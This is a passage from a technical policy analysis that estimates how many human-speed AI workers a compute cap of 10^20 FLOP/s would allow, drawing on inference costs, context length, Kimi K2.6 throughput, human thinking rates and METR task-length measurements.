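How far a company exceeds the cap depends heavily on how a regulator counts compute. For its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total in autumn 2025. Around 44 percent of them, or 480,000, were for inference. This inference fleet had a nominal speed of 4.8×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 9.5×10^20 at 8 bits.

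Epoch AI estimated that the fleet performed around 10^25 operations a day, an average of about 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s, which is slightly above the cap. This is 24 percent of the nominal speed at 16 bits, but Epoch AI assumed that the models ran at 4 bits on chips that support it and at 8 bits on the rest. The average is about 12 percent of the 8-bit speed, within the 5 to 30 percent utilization that Epoch AI considers plausible. Across that range, the fleet would achieve between half and almost three times the cap.

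If the law converted everything to 16-bit equivalents, each 8-bit operation would count as half an operation. OpenAI's achieved rate would then fall to at most 6×10^19 FLOP/s, under the cap. The table shows the four results for the same fleet in autumn 2025, treated as one system.

| What the regulator counts | FLOP/s | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal speed at 8 bits | 9.5×10^20 | 9.5 |
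| Nominal speed at 16 bits | 4.8×10^20 | 4.8 |
| Operations performed, each counted once | 1.2×10^20 | 1.2 |
| Operations performed, converted from 8-bit to 16-bit | 6×10^19 | 0.6 |

More than a year ago, one company's inference service already exceeded the cap on three of these four counts. It was well over on the nominal counts, but on the third the excess is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

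The definition of a system matters much more than any of these choices. Most of OpenAI's computation went to separate conversations that didn't influence one another. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so a reply produced at 100 tokens per second needed at most 6×10^13 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of the cap. An ordinary chatbot service therefore complies easily if each conversation counts as its own system. If the whole service counts as one system, the cap would have required OpenAI to shut down about four-fifths of its inference chips, measured by their nominal 16-bit speed.

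If compute is measured per cluster, the result depends on how the operator arranges its machines. OpenAI could have divided the 480,000 H100-equivalents into five clusters, each just below the cap at 16 bits, and kept every chip. Copies of a model in different clusters could still work together by exchanging text, which takes very little network capacity. To limit the size of a connected group of AI workers, a regulator would also have to monitor or restrict messages between clusters.

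## From operations per second to tokens per second

The headcount formula depends on the compute used per token, which the worked example so far has set at 2×10^11 FLOP. A token takes more compute when the model has more earlier text to take into account, and a model may have to read thousands of tokens before it writes one. Chips also deliver only part of their nominal rate. Together, these can reduce the headcount by a factor of a thousand. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dividing 10^20 FLOP/s by the basic compute per token gives 1.6 billion tokens per second, but a realistic estimate is between about 1 million and 56 million.

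### The cost of one token

The basic cost of a token is the familiar two operations per active parameter:

**FLOP per token for the weights = 2 × active parameters**

Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, so this part of the computation takes 64 billion FLOP per token.

The rest comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each earlier token, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the new token with every key to find out which earlier tokens matter, and then adds up the values, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most. It does this many times over, in dozens of layers that each contain dozens of attention "heads". Every number in a key or value requires one multiplication and one addition:

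**FLOP per token for attention = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers**

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value. Epoch AI uses this form in its May 2026 estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the term as 4 × head dimension × input length × heads × layers, which is identical when keys and values have the same length.

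Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and each key and value has 128 numbers. Each earlier token therefore adds about 2 million FLOP to the compute needed for a new one. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as multiplying by the weights.

That is the compute needed while the model reads its input. Attention takes about four times as much while the model generates output, because Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention. In each layer, the model stores one compressed list of about 512 numbers per token instead of full keys and values for every head, and it does its comparisons directly on these lists. This takes more arithmetic but far less memory. During output, attention takes as much compute as the weights at only 8,000 tokens of context. At 128,000 tokens, it takes about a trillion FLOP per token, 16 times as much as the weights.

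### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing all the earlier tokens at every step.

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a chip reads input (prefill), while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it writes output (decode). The chip must fetch each weight from memory before using it. During prefill, it applies each fetched weight to thousands of tokens, but during decode it has only one new token per user to apply it to.

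A GB200 NVL72 rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory. At its nominal 4-bit speed, it could do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Serving a single user requires only four operations per byte, because each 4-bit weight fills half a byte and is used in two operations per token. The rack's arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators avoid most of this waste by processing many users' requests together in a batch, so that each weight they fetch serves everyone. Erdil gives the batch size at which fetching the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

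**Critical batch size = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s / (2 × bytes read per second)**

The critical batch size is about 310 tokens for the GB200 rack at 4 bits and about 300 for an H100 at 16 bits. Adding users below this size raises total output and slows each user only slightly, while adding more above it slows everyone down without raising total output.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 50 at random, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 87 percent of the experts. Kimi K2.6 therefore has to fetch nearly all of its 1 trillion parameters at each step, even though it uses only 32 billion per token. This raises the critical batch size about thirtyfold, to roughly 10,000 tokens.

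Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per user, because each user has a separate cache. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens of context and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000, and the chips must read all of it at every step. In Epoch AI's calculation for 8,000-token inputs, reading the caches takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits token generation at any batch size.

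Two common techniques use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. With chunked prefill, the chips read new requests while they wait for the data they need from memory to write tokens. With speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step and keeps those that match its own choices. Epoch AI puts the gain from speculative decoding at about three times for writing alone and 1.6 to 2 times overall. Rejected guesses still use operations, so they would count toward a cap on operations performed.

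Adding hardware also speeds up a single copy only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil estimates that a model with GPT-4's reported design could write at most 56 tokens per second on H100s, using 173 of them, while a small model with 8 billion parameters could reach 966. An operator at the cap who wanted fewer, faster workers could not exceed these speeds, and would also have to use smaller batches, which waste more of the hardware.

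### Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's racks

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate combines these effects. It assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens per second. It also assumes that each request produces 1,000 output tokens from an input of 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for a typical coding agent, or 128,000 for an agent late in a long session.

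For an 8,000-token input on a GB200 rack, the arithmetic of reading takes about 1 millisecond per user. Writing 1,000 tokens requires 868 milliseconds to fetch the weights, which is shared by all users, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user to fetch the caches. If the rack overlaps reading and writing perfectly, 100 users would get about 109,000 tokens per second in total, and 870 users would get about 667,000. At around 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches stop helping. That limit assumes the arithmetic of writing takes 0.5 milliseconds per user, but Epoch AI uses 0.3 in an earlier step of the derivation, which would put the limit nearer 1,090 users. With 25,000-token inputs, the rack reaches its limit at 130 users.

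Real systems are slower than this idealized model, which overestimated measured performance by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI corrected it using 111 runs from InferenceX, a public collection of inference benchmarks. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. Three adjustments gave the best fit:

- 65 percent compute efficiency, meaning that chips reach 65 percent of their nominal FLOP/s when arithmetic is the limit;
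- 30 percent bandwidth efficiency, which also covers time spent moving data between chips;
- a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

After these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000-token inputs fell from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The new figure is still partly an extrapolation, because the fastest benchmark runs used far fewer than 72 chips. For all the GB200 and GB300 racks together, Epoch AI estimates 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

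### The cap in tokens per second

If a regulator counts nominal speed at 4 bits, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 139 GB200 racks. At 400,000 tokens per second each, they would produce about 56 million tokens per second. The table's figures for longer inputs assume that a GB200 rack slows down in the same proportion as the world total. The second column applies the two compute formulas to both stages and includes the reading that each output token requires. The last column assumes 10 tokens per second per thinker, as in the earlier example.

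| Input tokens per 1,000 written | FLOP per output token | Tokens per second, one rack | Tokens per second at the cap | Human-speed thinkers at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.7 trillion | 400,000 | 56 million | 5.6 million |
| 25,000 | 2.5 trillion | 120,000 | 17 million | 1.7 million |
| 128,000 | 26 trillion | 10,000 | 1.4 million | 140,000 |

The same FLOP/s thus supports about one-fortieth as many agents when each has a long context. Dividing the world totals by the combined speed of all the racks gives slightly lower figures for the cap, from 47 million tokens per second down to 1.2 million. One reason is that a GB300 rack has 50 percent more 4-bit speed than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. A cap on FLOP/s doesn't limit memory bandwidth, so an operator could run somewhat more agents by choosing chips with more bandwidth per FLOP/s.

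Even the short-input figure is 28 times lower than the 1.6 billion tokens per second that the weights formula alone gives. Most of the gap arises because the model processes eight input tokens for every output token and computes attention over all of them, which raises the computation per output token from 64 billion FLOP to about 700 billion, a factor of 11. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from utilization. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens per second at 700 billion FLOP each performs 2.8×10^17 FLOP/s, about 40 percent of its nominal rate.

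This is higher than the 5 to 30 percent that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI in its estimate of digital workers. The higher figure is for a rack that always has enough requests to fill its batches. A real service has quiet hours and must keep spare capacity for busy ones. If the law counted operations performed, the cap would allow about 140 million tokens per second with short inputs and 4 million with long ones.

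The headcount formula works for a request like this only if "FLOP per token" includes the reading. In the earlier example, the 2×10^11 figure covered only the weights. Kimi K2.6 needs a third as many FLOP per token by that measure, but once reading, attention and utilization are included, the cap allows only 5.6 million copies, compared with 50 million in the example.

### How much of the long-context penalty is avoidable

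The fortyfold drop comes mostly from reading the input. In the 128,000-token case, the model reads the entire input from scratch and writes only 1,000 tokens, so reading accounts for more than 95 percent of the operations. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats every request as a single exchange for simplicity. An agent mid-task usually sends the same history again with a little added, and the operator can keep the cache from the previous step instead of processing the history again. Prices reflect this. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens of cached input and $6.25 per million tokens of new input added to the cache, according to Epoch AI's comparison of how GPT and Claude models handle long contexts.

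Suppose the agent has 128,000 tokens of cached history and reads 1,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Kimi K2.6 then needs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per output token instead of 26 trillion. Memory becomes the bottleneck, because the rack must read 4.5 gigabytes of cache per agent at each step. At 30 percent bandwidth efficiency, a GB200 rack could make about 38,000 of these reads per second, so a system at the cap could write roughly 5 million tokens per second, or more with speculative decoding. This agent needs about 7 times as much arithmetic and 15 times as much cache reading as one with 8,000 tokens of cached history, so the penalty for long context is probably a factor of 7 to 15, not 40.

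Newer architectures reduce it further. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that at a context of 1 million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs 27 percent of the FLOP per token and 10 percent of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. V4-Pro compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries, and some of its layers then process only the entries that appear most relevant.

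In DeepSeek's later model, V4.1-Flash, the arithmetic per token grows little with context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to 1 million raises the operations needed to write a token, weighted by their precision, by only a quarter. Several layers share the same cached entries, so the part of the cache that grows with context takes up 890 bytes per token, compared with about 35,000 for Kimi K2.6. The model uses 16 billion active parameters when it writes and 8 billion when it reads, which suits agents that read much more than they write.

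For a model like this, an agent with a long cached history needs little more compute than one with a short history. Without caching, it would still need about 13 times as much, because the model has to process 16 times as many tokens even if attention takes almost no compute. The fortyfold figure therefore applies to one architecture and one pattern of use, and a regulator who relied on it would underestimate how many long-context agents a system at the cap could run.

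The leading closed models are harder to place. Epoch AI sent several of them prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and timed how long each took to start replying. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the delay grew faster than the length of the prompt, as it would with full attention. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to Sol's delay at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at 1 million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the same increase added 0.13 seconds at either length. Claude Opus 5's delay also looked close to linear in prompt length, but the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

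GPT-6 Astra showed the same upward curve as the GPT-5.6 models. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the term responsible for the curve was 59 percent smaller than in GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI may also be moving toward attention that needs less compute. Response times are indirect evidence, since they include network delays and queues and do not measure how many operations a model performs. They still suggest that two developers with similarly capable products can need quite different amounts of compute for long contexts.

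### FLOP per token for frontier models

The leading closed developers do not publish how many active parameters their models have, or whether those models use a mixture of experts. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* put the leading models of its time at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5, based on a guess of 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Open models give firmer numbers. The largest in the next table is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The table's last column divides 10^20 FLOP/s by the compute per token for the weights alone, so it is a ceiling that no real service would reach.

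| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token, weights only | Ceiling at the cap, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (writing) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion | 1.6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 1 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 480 million |
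| GPT-4 (leaked) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 560 billion | 180 million |
| GPT-5 (estimated) | not public | 50–300 billion | 100–600 billion | 170 million to 1 billion |

The FLOP per token needed for a given level of reasoning performance can fall over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research implying that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks, which would be a tenfold drop.

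Outsiders have tried to infer the size of closed models from their prices and speeds. Li estimates that this approach is uncertain by a factor of two or more, because it depends on assumptions about hardware and batch sizes. Li instead asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model can't work out an obscure founding date by reasoning, so it has to store the date, and storing facts requires parameters. After calibrating the test on 93 open models of known size, Li can estimate a closed model's size to within about a factor of three.

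Even that may be optimistic. The paper became known for estimating that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, corrected problems with the questions and scoring and arrived at about 1.5 trillion, with wide error bars. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) is more cautious and estimates only minimum sizes, based on how much well-known text a model has memorized. Its highest minimum for an OpenAI model was 217 billion parameters, for GPT-5.3 Chat. Its minimums for the main Google and Anthropic models were above 400 billion.

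All these methods are better at estimating total parameters than active ones, but the compute needed per token depends on the active ones. The four recent open models in the table have 27 to 35 times as many total parameters as active ones. GPT-4's reported ratio was about 6. If GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, about 45 billion to 230 billion could be active, which would require 90 to 460 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention.

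Kimi K2.6 probably takes less compute to run than the leading closed models. Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. If the rest of GPT-5's computation grew in proportion to its active parameters, the cap would allow 6 to 36 million tokens per second with short inputs, instead of 56 million. The largest closed models of late 2026 may fall outside that range. A model with a trillion active parameters would need 2 trillion FLOP per token for its weights alone, and under the same assumptions the cap would allow it fewer than 2 million tokens per second.

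## How fast a person thinks, measured in tokens

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 56 million tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with short inputs. Dividing that by the number of tokens per second a person thinks gives the number of human-speed workers. The examples so far have used 10 tokens per second. Published estimates of AI workforces use rates from 1.7 to 13.3, with no measurements cited to support them. Still, that range spans only a factor of eight, so human thinking speed is one of the smaller uncertainties in the number of workers.

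### Rates that AI estimates assume

Since a token averages three quarters of a word, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the slowest rate. It assumes that people think at 100 tokens per minute, or 1.7 per second. That is about 75 words per minute, less than half the speed of a narrator reading aloud. Aschenbrenner calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and supports it only by asking readers to consider their own internal monologue.

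Aguirre wrote in 2023 that an AI needs around 7 tokens per second (315 words per minute) "to keep up with human thought", but cited no source. Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second, to cover everything a person reads, thinks and writes at work. This comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, compared with 48,000 at Aschenbrenner's rate. Epoch AI considered counting only the words a person speaks or writes, but expected this to undercount because people think much more than they say. Epoch AI doesn't explain in its article where the 380 comes from.

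The fastest rate comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. *Compute Forecast* equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which means a person would think at 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second. Elsewhere, it treats 230 tokens per second as around 20 times human speed, which implies about 11.5 tokens per second for a person.

### Measured rates of speech, reading and inner speech

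Researchers have much better data on how fast people speak and read than on how fast they think. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 160 words per minute (3.6 tokens per second) as the recommended pace for narrating a presentation in English, and 120 (2.7 tokens per second) for an advanced typist. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts silent reading of non-fiction higher, at 238 words per minute (5.3 tokens per second).

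Zheng and Meister estimate a higher reading speed from eye movements. A reader's eyes typically rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 characters per second. At five characters per word, that is 336 to 540 words per minute, or 7.5 to 12 tokens per second. Epoch AI's 380 words per minute falls within this range, so it could plausibly be a reading speed. People who skim can reach 700 words per minute, but they understand less.

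Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is much harder to time because nobody else can hear it. When people say a phrase silently and then aloud, the average durations do not differ significantly, which suggests that fully worded inner speech is roughly as fast as ordinary speech. But inner speech often leaves out most of the words.

One attempt to account for this shorthand produced a far higher rate. The blog post *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute* reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which people silently solved verbal problems while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards, the participants reported their terse inner speech and expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved each problem. The rate of 4,000 words per minute, or 89 tokens per second, counts the words in the expanded version. If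 someone thought "too late, bus" and later explained this in thirty words, all thirty would count.

This is a poor measure of how fast people talk to themselves, but it raises a problem for the headcount. A language model that reasons in writing may have to spell out steps that a person can think in shorthand. If so, a second of human thought would correspond to many more tokens than the person says inwardly. The experiment can't show how many more, because participants may have added reasoning when they explained themselves.

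Self-reports are also unreliable. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who has studied inner experience for 50 years, says in Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* that almost everyone believes they have inner speech all the time, and that people are "ignorant about their own inner experience". This is a good reason to distrust any rate based on introspection, including Aschenbrenner's.

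### What the choice of rate does to the headcount

The table divides 56 million tokens per second by each rate.

| Basis for the rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Human-speed thinkers at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monologue (Situational Awareness) | 75 | 1.7 | 34 million |
| Typing | 120 | 2.7 | 21 million |
| Narration | 160 | 3.6 | 16 million |
| Silent reading | 238 | 5.3 | 11 million |
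| Human thought (Aguirre) | 315 | 7 | 8 million |
| Human thought (Epoch AI) | 380 | 8.4 | 6.6 million |
| Earlier examples | 450 | 10 | 5.6 million |
| Human thought (Dean) | 600 | 13.3 | 4.2 million |
| Inner speech, expanded into full statements | 4,000 | 89 | 630,000 |

The last row doesn't belong with the others because it counts words that people supplied after they had finished thinking. Without it, the headcount ranges from 4.2 million to 34 million, a factor of about eight. Including it widens the range to a factor of 53. Counting worker-equivalents deals with the shorthand problem more directly.

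The factor of eight is the same for any model or context length. With 128,000-token inputs read from scratch, a system at the cap produces about 1.4 million tokens per second, enough for 105,000 to 840,000 thinkers. Even the higher figure is well below the lowest for short inputs, so context length matters more here than the choice of human rate.

The earlier examples use 10 tokens per second, which is toward the fast end, so their headcounts are somewhat low. The headcounts would be higher still if the human rate were averaged over the whole day, because people do not read or talk without a break. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. Assuming 16 waking hours a day, that is only 4 to 57 words per waking minute. Taking in words is not the same as thinking, so this range can't replace the rates in the table, but it suggests that few people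 keep up 380 words per minute for eight hours.

### Human behavior at 10 bits per second

Human speed can also be measured in information instead of words. Zheng and Meister conclude that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, a good guesser can identify one of about a million things with 20 such answers. The other player took only a few seconds to think of it, which suggests a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

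For typing, they multiply the speed of an advanced typist by the information in English text:

**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. After "q", for instance, the next letter is almost certainly "u". Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

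Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results, so slow fingers can't be the main explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the competitor absorbed nearly 12 bits per second. In memory contests, which require people to retain what they see for longer, the record holder for binary digits recalled 1,467 after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits per second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 18 bits per second.

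The same survey lists higher rates for recognizing objects (30 to 50 bits per second) and for speech in 17 languages (39 bits per second), although the speech figure is too high because it still includes much of the redundancy of language. Ten bits per second is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

It also covers only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Xie and Alanwar describe an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which they believe uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The objection matters less when comparing people with language models, which mainly imitate deliberate thought.

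Converting 10 bits per second into tokens per second depends on how many bits a token carries. At one bit per character, an average English token carries a little under 4 bits, so a person would think at 2.7 tokens per second. This is the typist's speed in the formula, so the conversion adds no new information. If a model chose from a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, each token would carry almost 17 bits, a person would think at 0.6 tokens per second, and the cap would allow 93 million thinkers, but tokens in real text are far from equally likely.

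No fixed conversion rate between information and computation can solve this problem, because the two don't vary together. The word "America" carries almost no information after "the United States of", but a model ordinarily does about as much arithmetic to produce it as to produce a surprising word.

Bits also measure the outcome of thinking, while a reasoning model's tokens include the intermediate steps. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 equally likely moves. The choice carries 5 bits, so the player's rate is less than 0.01 bits per second. A model might write thousands of tokens before choosing the same move.

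### Thought without words

A more basic objection to all these rates is that much of human thinking doesn't depend on language. Xie and Alanwar review the evidence for this. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe. Understanding computer code engages the brain's language network weakly or not at all. Adults who report little inner speech do worse than others on rhymes and verbal memory, but about as well on other tasks.

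A programmer could therefore see how to fix a bug without saying anything inwardly, and a count of inner words would not include that thought. The count would also leave out most of the brain's processing of sensory input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, a hundred million times the 10 bits per second expressed in behavior.

A token count can also leave out part of what a model does. A model performs tens or hundreds of billions of operations between tokens, and the intermediate results don't appear in the text. Some experimental models reason in internal lists of numbers instead of written steps. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which this outperformed written reasoning on several tasks. If such models became common, the headcount formula would need the compute per reasoning step, and it would be much less clear how many steps per second correspond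 to human speed.

The usual reply is that the human rate is only a unit for counting copies. Halving it from 10 tokens per second to 5 doubles the headcount to 11.2 million, but each copy then runs at half the speed, and the total is still 56 million tokens per second. The ratio of headcounts between two caps, or between two models under the same cap, is the same at any rate, so it doesn't matter for these comparisons whether people think in words.

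Zheng and Meister's work also gives some support for treating one copy as one person. They stress that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A copy of a model likewise writes one token after another, so 5.6 million copies at least resemble 5.6 million people in the number of lines of thought they can follow at once.

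The reply fails when someone compares the headcount with the staff of a real organization. That comparison requires worker-equivalents, because an AI that thinks at human speed may get much more or much less done than a person.

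## Counting by finished work

Counting worker-equivalents means replacing thinking speed in the headcount formula with the number of tokens an AI uses to do work that takes a human an hour.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software work that would take a person an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens for each second the person would have worked, compared with 8.4 per second for human thought. Counting finished work therefore cuts the number of AI workers by a factor of roughly 3 to 30.

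With short inputs, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows Kimi K2.6 to generate about 56 million tokens per second, or 4.8 trillion a day. If a person's thinking amounts to 240,000 tokens per workday, that matches the thinking of 20 million people. But if Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5, an eight-hour day of software work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the daily total matches the work of only 600,000 to 6 million people.

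Epoch AI prices all of GPT-5's tokens as output, at $10 per million, so an hour of debugging costs $1 to $10. If many of those tokens were input that the model had already processed, the work took much less computation than that cost suggests.

### How METR times people and scores AI

The tasks in this comparison come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents, marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fitted a curve to the results:

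**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (human time for the task / time horizon)^b)**

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the AI succeeds half the time. The exponent b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that the method is attractive because it puts models released over six years on one scale, even though no single test could challenge them all.

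A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes means it has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person that long. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, although neither model had changed.

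One of the method's two weaknesses as a basis for counting workers is that its human times come from contractors. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. A contractor who has never seen a piece of software will usually need longer to fix it than the employee who maintains it. Using the employee's time instead would raise the AI's token use per human hour and lower the headcount.

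The other weakness is that a time horizon doesn't fully specify how many tokens the AI may use, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a July note on measuring agents by their spending. This matters little if an agent stops making progress long before it has cost as much as a person. But recent agents often keep making progress as they spend more, so their tokens per human hour partly reflect the budget the tester chose.

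### Larger budgets and longer tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 percent. AISI also found that agents need more computation for tasks that take people longer, both on its own cybersecurity tasks and on METR's software tasks.

Longer tasks seem to need disproportionately more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the time horizon of leading models on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. The smaller budget is 1.25 million tokens per human hour and the larger is 3.6 million. If this pattern holds, doubling the length of a task nearly triples the tokens it takes,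 and one eight-hour task needs about three times as many tokens as eight one-hour tasks.

These budgets overstate typical use because they are upper limits, and an agent may finish an easy task with most of its tokens unused. Newer models also solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, so a fixed compute cap allows more AI workers. However, multiplying a one-hour figure by eight, as Epoch AI does, probably gives too few tokens for work that takes a day.

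### Why most of an agent's tokens are cheap

Another estimate is based on what SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the InferenceX benchmarks, reported spending on Claude Opus 4.7 for jobs such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. In a 2026 forum discussion of AI's energy use, one participant inferred from these records that eight hours of analyst work cost roughly $7 to $30. SemiAnalysis estimated that it actually paid $0.99 per million tokens, so eight hours of work would take about 7 to 30 million tokens.

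The post under discussion had assumed far more, between 40 million and 1.3 billion tokens per workday. Its author then lowered the central estimate from about 140 million to around 10 million. The author kept a wide range because analysts' tasks may be easier to hand over to AI than work that depends on judgment or a lot of background knowledge.

Even 7 million tokens is about 30 times what Epoch AI assumes a person thinks in a day. But the model has already read nearly all of these tokens. An agent resends its history to the model at each step, and the provider counts all of it as input.

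Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. By the end, the history contains 100,000 tokens, but the meter has counted about 5 million input tokens, because it counted the first thousand 99 times, the next thousand 98 times, and so on.

Because of the KV cache, few of those 5 million tokens need a new pass through the weights. Comparing each new token with the cached entries still takes computation, which counts as part of processing that token.

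SemiAnalysis' own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90 percent of the input came from the cache. The list prices for Opus 4.7 were $0.50 per million cached tokens, $5 for new input and $25 for output. At exactly 90 percent cached, a million tokens would cost about $1.03:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Cost within each million tokens |
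|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 89.7% | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| New input | 10.0% | $5 | $0.50 |
| Output | 0.3% | $25 | $0.08 |

If the analyst jobs had the same mix, the model wrote only about 23,000 to 100,000 tokens to do a person's workday of work. That is less than half of the 240,000 tokens a person would think in that time, though the model read far more.

A token count that doesn't separate the three kinds is therefore hard to use. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about 24 million per person per day. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens per output token and concludes that each employee received about 1 million output tokens a day. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 300 to 1, the figure would be 78,000.

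### Failed attempts

Agents also spend tokens on work that fails. If a share p of attempts succeeds and someone can tell which ones failed, an operator can discard the failures and try again:

**Cost per finished task = cost per attempt / p**

At a success rate of 50 percent, each finished task takes two attempts on average, which halves the headcount.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, has the best recent data on success in real work. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help. The table gives the success rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and adds the attempts per finished task that the formula implies.

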